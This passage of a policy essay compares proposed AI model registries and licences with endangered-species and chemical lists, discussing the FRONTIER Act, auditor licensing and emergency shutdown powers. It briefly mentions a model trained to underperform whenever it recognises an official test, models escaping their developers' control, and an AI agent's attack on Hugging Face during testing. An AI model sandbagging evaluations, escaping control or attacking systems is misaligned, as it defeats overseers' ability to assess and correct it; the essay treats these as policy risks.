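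The rules also give laboratories that seldom use a listed pathogen a reason to destroy their stocks. Destroying stocks leaves fewer places from which the pathogen can escape, which is partly what Congress wanted, but it may also leave fewer people who know how to work with it. The same trade-off arises when an AI developer abandons a model because of a licence. However, officials already understand the danger of a listed pathogen, while the abandoned model might have turned out to be harmless.

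### Woodpeckers and early logging

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes killing or harming it. In 1975 the Interior Department defined harm to include damaging habitat badly enough to injure the animal, and the Supreme Court upheld a broad definition in 1995. A forest owner could therefore lose the right to cut trees if a listed bird lived there, while the owner of an identical forest without the bird could cut at any time.

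In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied how the Act affected forests suitable for the red-cockaded woodpecker, a bird listed since 1970. The woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and can feed in trees that are about 30 or older. Under guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. Because the birds travel up to 15 miles to find new habitat, an owner with colonies nearby had reason to expect them to settle on the land.

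Lueck and Michael set out the owner's choice in a short model. Let g be the chance that woodpeckers move in, δ the chance that officials then find them, R the income the owner would lose, and E the cost of cutting the trees before the best time. Cutting early pays when:

gδR > E

If R is $100,000, g is 20 per cent and δ is 50 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is $10,000, so the owner will cut early if doing so costs less. If officials search thoroughly enough to find every colony, δ rises to 100 per cent and the expected loss doubles to $20,000, so more owners will cut early.

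Better detection thus increases this kind of avoidance, whereas it would deter an owner from secretly killing the birds. Cutting an empty forest, unlike killing the birds, was legal. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders even recommended keeping land unsuitable for protected species, which it called the "scorched earth" technique. Better detection likewise doesn't deter an AI developer that lawfully stays under a threshold.

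To test the model, Lueck and Michael used a federal survey that visited the same forest plots in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Their sample was 1,199 privately owned plots of suitable forest in North Carolina. Owners harvested 385 of them between the visits. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and controlled for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

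Owners with more woodpecker colonies nearby were more likely to cut their trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated chance of harvest was 44.1 per cent with no colonies within 15 miles, 44.3 per cent with seven, and 50.9 per cent with 171, the average in the five counties where the birds were most common. Going from seven colonies to 171 also lowered the age of the trees at harvest by about 3.3 years.

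Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners made large changes than that every owner cut slightly earlier. If a tenth of owners switched from cutting trees at 70 years to cutting them at 40, the average cutting age would fall by three years. One owner, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40 to protect himself against a growing woodpecker population on his land.

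Having many woodpeckers nearby led to about seven extra harvests per 100 such stands. This effect was moderate, but it mattered for the birds. Lueck and Michael estimate that in the Sandhills region alone, owners cut an additional 4,125 to 13,318 acres of mature pine in those years, enough to hold 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. Private land there had held only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

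The estimates have weaknesses. The results for colonies within 10 and 15 miles were statistically significant, but the result for those within 5 miles wasn't. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots may already have been under restrictions that kept their owners from cutting. They also couldn't calculate the Act's overall effect, because it stopped some owners from cutting forests where woodpeckers already lived, and nobody knows how much of that habitat would otherwise have been cut.

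### Later evidence on the woodpecker

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, reports that owners close to known or perceived woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it. Byl (2015), in *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation*, estimates that North Carolina landowners were 25 per cent more likely to harvest mature pines if woodpeckers were nearby. For comparison, the rise from 44.1 to 50.9 per cent is an increase of about 15 per cent, although the two studies didn't measure the same thing.

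An earlier paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), found that industrial owners cut more timber in response to the risk of regulation, but other private owners didn't. AI developers are probably more like timber companies than like families that own woodland, because they have lawyers and plan their training runs in advance.

The effect also seems to have faded when the government became more flexible. From 1992 officials roughly halved the acreage of old pine that an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995 they started a "safe harbor" programme in the Sandhills, where owners who agreed to protect an existing number of birds faced no further restrictions if more arrived. In an unpublished draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in a survey of 530 forest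 owners covering 1993 to 1997.

The draft suggests that the milder rules may have removed most of the motive, or that the survey may have lacked the details about timber needed to detect an effect. Another possible explanation is that all 530 owners in the survey were non-industrial, the group that hadn't responded in Michael's 1998 study. The result may therefore not be good evidence of how timber companies behaved in the 1990s.

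One detail in the survey supports the idea that owners try to avoid the restriction because of what it costs them. Some owners earned money by raking up pine needles, which gardeners buy as mulch. Woodpeckers don't interfere with raking, and the open forests they like are ideal for it. These owners didn't cut early when there were woodpeckers nearby, and may even have kept their trees longer. They faced the same list and legal ban as their neighbours, but stood to lose less income.

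Byl (2019), in *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act*, tested the safe harbor programme directly with data on individual parcels of land. Joining was associated with a fall in harvesting of 7 to 13 percentage points. Owners chose whether to join, and those who did may already have been less inclined to cut. Byl used two methods to compare them with similar owners who stayed out, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

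If the estimate is right, the promise of no further restrictions removed an effect about as large as the one Lueck and Michael had found in the 1980s, even though the birds stayed on the list. This suggests that developers may tolerate a list of AI models more readily if the law limits the consequences of listing. A government would find such a promise harder to make about models than about woodpeckers, because an unexpected ability in a model could endanger many people, while the owner of land with an extra colony loses some timber.

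### The same list with different consequences

The rules under the Endangered Species Act changed again when the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service (2026) rescinded their definition of harm, effective 14 September 2026. The agencies no longer treat habitat damage alone as a prohibited taking. According to National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition* (2026), federal agencies must still avoid destroying critical habitat when they carry out, fund or authorise a project, and state protections remain. But a private owner who only alters habitat will generally no longer need a federal permit.

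If the rule survives, most of the reason federal law gives landowners to cut pines before woodpeckers arrive will disappear, and so will the protection for trees where the birds already live. But the rule may not survive. Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule* reported seven pending lawsuits against it in October 2026. An owner who expects a court to restore the old definition has a reason to cut now, while the government considers cutting lawful.

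Something similar happened in North Carolina in 1999, when the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that within a few months landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year. If a legislature announces a licensing requirement for AI models well before it takes effect, developers could hurry their releases in the same way, though they might find this harder because training a frontier model takes longer than draining land.

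The Select Agent list changed in the opposite direction, from rules about transfers to a ban on unapproved possession. In both cases, the government greatly changed the consequences of being listed without having to change the entries. REACH includes such changes for individual substances in its normal process. A developer therefore has good reason to ask how long an AI registry will remain only informational.

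### How far the comparison goes

In all four fields, listing burdens whoever holds the listed item, and people near the boundary can sometimes legally stay off the list. The woodpecker studies suggest that people do this more when the burden is heavier. Pine-straw producers and owners in the safe harbor programme had less to fear and cut less timber. This fits the prediction that attaching a licence to an AI registry would increase avoidance, but the size of the effect in forests is no guide to its size among AI developers.

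The consequences of avoidance also vary. An owner who cuts down old pines destroys what the law was meant to protect. A plant that uses less of a toxic solvent to avoid paperwork reduces the hazard a little. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the rules could produce a safer model, or one that is just as dangerous but unreported.

The small number of frontier developers makes the effect harder to measure. Lueck and Michael needed more than a thousand plots to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. If researchers compared 20 models that were close to a threshold with 20 that weren't, a difference of that size would amount to one or two models, which could easily be chance. But officials can watch 20 models individually, which they can't do with every pine forest in North Carolina, and a developer that suddenly changed its plans would be conspicuous.

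AI models also change faster than the species and chemicals on other lists. The woodpecker listed in 1970 is the same species today, and n-hexane will have the same properties in 2050. The Candidate List had 250 entries in June 2025, according to V-Trust, and it grew by only three in the following seven months. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, and its developer can alter it after officials have examined it. If an evaluation took as long as a typical chemical assessment, few people would still be using the model when the evaluation was finished.

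The most serious difference is that an AI model's danger may be apparent only after testing, and the developer controls most of that testing. In other fields, a government biologist can find a woodpecker's nest, and independent chemists can study a solvent that anyone can buy.

A case from Texas shows that owners will pay for tests when the result can help them. After the government listed the golden-cheeked warbler in 1990, hundreds of landowners near Austin had their land surveyed for the bird and its habitat. If the land was clear, the Fish and Wildlife Service could give the owner a "bird letter" confirming that the restrictions didn't apply. According to a book by Mann and Plummer that Lueck and Michael cite in their 2004 draft, such a letter could raise a property's value by as much as 25 per cent.

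A developer might also pay for a thorough test if a good result earned it an official exemption from licensing. But a bird survey is easier to trust, because a surveyor knows what a warbler looks like, while an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability in a model may only have used the wrong prompts. Some landowners near Austin also cleared the trees where the birds nested, and a later survey would have correctly found no habitat there.

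## Which arrangements keep reporting and permission apart?

Landowners who joined North Carolina's safe harbor programme cut fewer trees once the government promised that new woodpeckers would bring no new restrictions. A legislature could similarly reassure AI developers by limiting the consequences of reporting. It could keep separate lists of reported and licensed models, restrict how officials use the information reported, rely on a power to stop models instead of requiring a licence, or license auditors instead of models.

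### Two lists with different bars

In a two-list scheme, developers must disclose models above a low threshold and get a licence for models above a higher one, and the rule for moving a model from one list to the other is published in law. For example, a country could put every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on its disclosure list. A government laboratory would then test each listed model's hacking ability, and any model that scored 60 or more out of 100 would move to the permission list and need a licence before release.

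The table compares this with a single list that requires both disclosure and a licence above 10^26 FLOP. It covers the fictional developer Calder's model and three invented rivals.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Test score | Duties under one list | Duties under two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 35 | Disclosure and a licence | Disclosure |
| Heron | 3 × 10^26 | 58 | Disclosure and a licence | Disclosure |
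| Kite | 8 × 10^26 | 85 | Disclosure and a licence | Disclosure and a licence |
| Wren | 2 × 10^25 | 65, if anyone tested it | None | None |

Calder's model is close to the lower compute threshold. With the costs used earlier ($0.5 million for disclosure, $40 million for a licence and $5 million for staying under the threshold), Calder would train a slightly smaller model to avoid a single list that required both disclosure and a licence. It would report the model if disclosure and licensing had separate lists.

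Heron is close to the upper bar, and two more points on the test would cost its developer $40 million. The developer could train Heron to do badly whenever it recognises the test. The second list therefore moves the incentive to cheat from the compute threshold to the test. But officials already have an entry for Heron and can compare its score with those of similar models, which makes cheating easier to catch. If depressing the score costs $5 million, cheating saves the developer $35 million. A fine then has to exceed $350 million to deter it when officials catch a tenth of cheats, but only $70 million when they catch half.

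Chance can also decide whether a model near the threshold needs a licence. If the threshold is 60 and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, a model that averages 62 will score below 60 about 31 per cent of the time. A developer that could take the test three times and submit the lowest result would avoid the licence requirement about 67 per cent of the time. Averaging four runs cuts the chance of a result below 60 to about 16 per cent. The published rule therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance, set a deadline for the decision and provide a way for a model to move back out of licensing.

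Wren, a small model that its developer trained to imitate a larger one, is dangerous enough to need a licence. Under both designs, nobody tests it because it falls below the compute threshold. Officials would need the power to designate such models for testing.

A model on the first list could later be moved to the second, as with the EU's two REACH lists. Developers would have a reason to avoid reporting if their own reports could trigger that move. The published rule prevents this if only the laboratory's test can trigger it.

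The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also sets several thresholds, none of which triggers a licence for a model. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register. The registration section closely follows New York's, but the fine for not filing is $10,000 a day instead of $1,000. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also have continuous outside assessment.

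Because the upper thresholds depend on money, a company like Calder would stay out of the top tier however dangerous its model was. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't move Calder into that tier later.

### Rules on what officials may do with a report

Requiring developers to test their models for dangers, whatever the results, removes the advantage of not looking. Anthropic (2026) proposes this requirement in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments. Large developers would have to test their models for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and publish a summary of the results. An outside evaluator would then review the developer's assessment.

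Developers could still test half-heartedly, though an evaluator with access to the model might notice. The duty also makes developers pay to test models that turn out to be harmless. It increases the number of hazardous tests, so the law would have to require secure test environments too.

A legislature could go further and forbid officials to use reported facts to require a licence. American aviation has a similar rule. Pilots can report unsafe events to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA may not use the reports or information derived from them to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty for it.

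The FAA loses little by forgiving a pilot who reports a mistake, because the mistake is usually over, but a report on an AI model may concern a danger that still exists. If Calder reported in March that its model could break into hospital networks, officials would know of the danger but couldn't require a licence until they found the same fact another way. If an attack followed in May, few people would accept that the government had been right to do nothing when it knew of the danger.

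The law would also have to settle whether officials can require a licence based on evidence that a report led them to. If they can't, a developer can protect itself from licensing by reporting every danger before anyone else finds it. If they can, they may read a developer's report, run their own test and demand a licence a month later, so a promise not to use the report itself would give the developer little protection. One compromise lets officials rely on tests that they run on every listed model anyway.

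An exception for emergencies discourages the most important reports. If an emergency stop would cost Calder $40 million and Calder thinks its report has a 1 per cent chance of leading to one, the expected cost of reporting is $0.9 million, less than the $5 million it costs to stay off the list. If Calder has found a severe danger, it may put the chance at 50 per cent, which raises the expected cost of reporting to $20.5 million. Officials would therefore need another source for the worst news, such as an outside evaluator or an employee whom the law protects from retaliation.

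The American proposals don't try to limit how officials use reports. The FRONTIER Act exempts outside assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, and Anthropic's framework would do the same for incident reports, but the government could still act on them. Under one option in the framework, an agency could act only on specific violations, one of which is a written finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. This prevents officials from acting on their own hunches, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to rate the risk below "significant".

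A less drastic arrangement is to treat developers more lightly if they report promptly. Kaplow and Shavell's work suggests lower fines for those who come forward, but most of a licence's cost comes from delay, which a faster decision would reduce and a lower fine would not. If developers that promptly reported a danger waited a third as long, the licence would cost Calder about $13.3 million instead of $40 million. The expected penalty needed to keep Calder on the list would fall from $35.5 million to about $8.8 million. But officials would have the least time to examine the models whose developers had warned them of a danger.

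The government could also assign reporting and licensing to separate offices. Officials who only collect reports have less reason to hesitate to list a model in doubtful cases, and developers may talk to them more freely. But governments already struggle to find enough experts for one office. A warning can also take months to get from the reporting office to the licensing office. The FRONTIER Act only partly separates the work. An Under Secretary of Commerce receives the reports and the Secretary issues emergency orders, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that official before issuing an order.

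### Stopping a model that needed no permission

If authorities can stop a model but don't have to approve it first, a developer can report its model and release it without waiting, so reporting is much less of a burden. The EU already has such a power to stop models. In the United States, three proposals from 2026 differ on who could stop a model and what role the courts would play.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to it in one of several ways, for example by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The power covers development and internal use as well as release.

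If the Secretary served a provisional order on Calder on 1 June, Calder would have until 11 June to request a hearing. Unless the danger was too urgent, it would already have had notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, and would bear the burden of showing that the evidence supported the order. The order would lapse on 16 July at the latest unless a final order, with written reasons, replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Courts could review the provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds, so Calder might lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison.

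The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act against a model that poses such a risk today even if no attack is in sight. A court might read the definition more strictly.

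Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge in the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The harm thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The company's June framework gave legislators more options, including an agency that could impose fines and bans itself. It listed court enforcement as one safeguard against overreach, with fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary measures for urgent cases.

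A judge would be harder to use for political bargaining, and developers might report more freely if they expected fewer stops. But the department would have to gather enough evidence to satisfy a court while the model stayed in use. Reuters reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has a direct interest in this question after the export controls of June 2026.

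LawAI, Bullock's institute, called those export controls a de facto licensing regime and argued that they showed an urgent need for legislation. Both bills would limit such improvised action. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a lesser security concern might still be able to use export controls. Anthropic's draft seems to close this gap, because it would bar every other federal agency or officer from suspending a model.

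The third proposal came from talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. On 11 September Reuters reported that they were considering a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, though it was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

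| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, with details undecided |
| What role would courts have? | Review after a final order | Decision before any stop | Hearing a company's challenge |
| What could officials do before an emergency? | Receive reports and order new assessments | Receive evaluators' findings | Demand proof of precautions and send auditors |

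The last row matters for dangers that are serious but not imminent. If Kite's assessor told the Commerce Department that the model's safeguards were inadequate, the FRONTIER Act would give the developer 14 days to say what it will do. But the text sets no penalty for declining the recommended fixes, though the department might try to make some of them mandatory by regulation. Officials could again know of a danger and be unable to act. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A duty of care would be one such tool. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) went further and asked the Senate for binding safety standards written by the government.

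A power to order shutdowns can also fail to cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its agent's attack on Hugging Face. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

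### What has happened since the elections

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had reached a standstill. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

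The bill's July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers on matters such as risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. It could therefore replace New York's registry with a very similar federal one. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) reported that Congress had no clear consensus on the core ideas or on whether federal rules should override state ones. President Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough, and the new majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

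### Licensing the auditor

The licence in the FRONTIER Act is for assessors, not developers. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that this top tier contains roughly five companies. The annual audit for large developers checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

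To get a licence as an IVO, an organisation submits a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The department must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The IVO then gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

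This arrangement reduces two of the distortions that a combined list creates. The developer no longer writes the only account of its model, and it doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing it. The developer can still try to mislead the assessor, although refusing access could cost it up to $1 million a day. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the audits in an earlier draft because they could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

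*The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of writing technical standards into law, which lets methods improve without a new statute. However, the bill's standard is broader than a safety test, because precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who is an expert in cyberattacks has no special ability to judge the value of a model that designs medicines.

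The larger problem is that developers choose their assessors. For its annual audits, the FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on the result, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule for its evaluators. Neither rule stops a developer from hiring someone else next year. If an assessor earns $20 million a year from Kite's developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, writing that report costs the assessor $6 million in expected income for the next year alone. With only about five possible clients, it would struggle to replace the work.

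The threat of losing its licence discourages an IVO from being lenient. If the licence is worth $50 million, leniency becomes unprofitable once it raises the chance of revocation by more than 12 percentage points. The bill would require the department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives the IVO a good reason to record what it finds. But the bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection may make more organisations willing to do the work, but it will also reduce the legal risk of doing it badly.

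An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are hired can make their reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The results also may not carry over fully to AI audits, because pollution is easier to remeasure than a model's hidden abilities.

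Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests similar remedies. Agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. But Anthropic's draft bill lets developers pay evaluators directly, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require random assignment either, but it lets the department order a second assessment to check the first, and congressional auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

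The idea has also spread through state bills, studies and pilots from California to Connecticut, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, which developed the IVO model. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to look for the body that is easiest to satisfy. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints about misconduct. Enrolment would identify auditors to customers but wouldn't establish that they are competent, which a licence like the FRONTIER Act's is meant to do.

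### Is one list simpler and harder to evade?

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework would have used one register for both reporting and permission, and there is a good argument for doing so. Developers would deal with one threshold and one office. Officials wouldn't have to argue about which list a model belonged on, and a warning couldn't get lost between two departments.

A two-list scheme can keep much of this simplicity. A developer could fill in one form and receive one identifier, while the law imposed different duties at different thresholds. The public entry would have to show clearly whether a model had a licence or had only been reported.

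The claim about evasion is partly right. Under one list with a compute threshold, Heron's developer can't escape the licence by having the model do badly on a test. It would have to cut training compute by two-thirds, which would probably damage the product. Two lists give it an easier way to avoid the licence. But Calder, whose model is just above the threshold, can easily get it off a single list, whereas with two lists the model stays on the disclosure list.

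Under the invented figures used earlier to set the bars for listing, requiring a licence for Calder's model produces a net loss of 25 if the model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Failing to require one for Heron also loses 25 if Heron has a 30 per cent chance. Because these losses are equal, one list does better if more models like Heron would cheat the test than models like Calder's would have to wait for needless licences. Two lists do better in the opposite case, and they also bring in reports from developers that would otherwise have stayed below the threshold.

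Nobody knows either number for real developers. The case for two lists over one would get stronger as official tests became harder to cheat, and weaker if developers learned to hide abilities faster than testers learned to find them.
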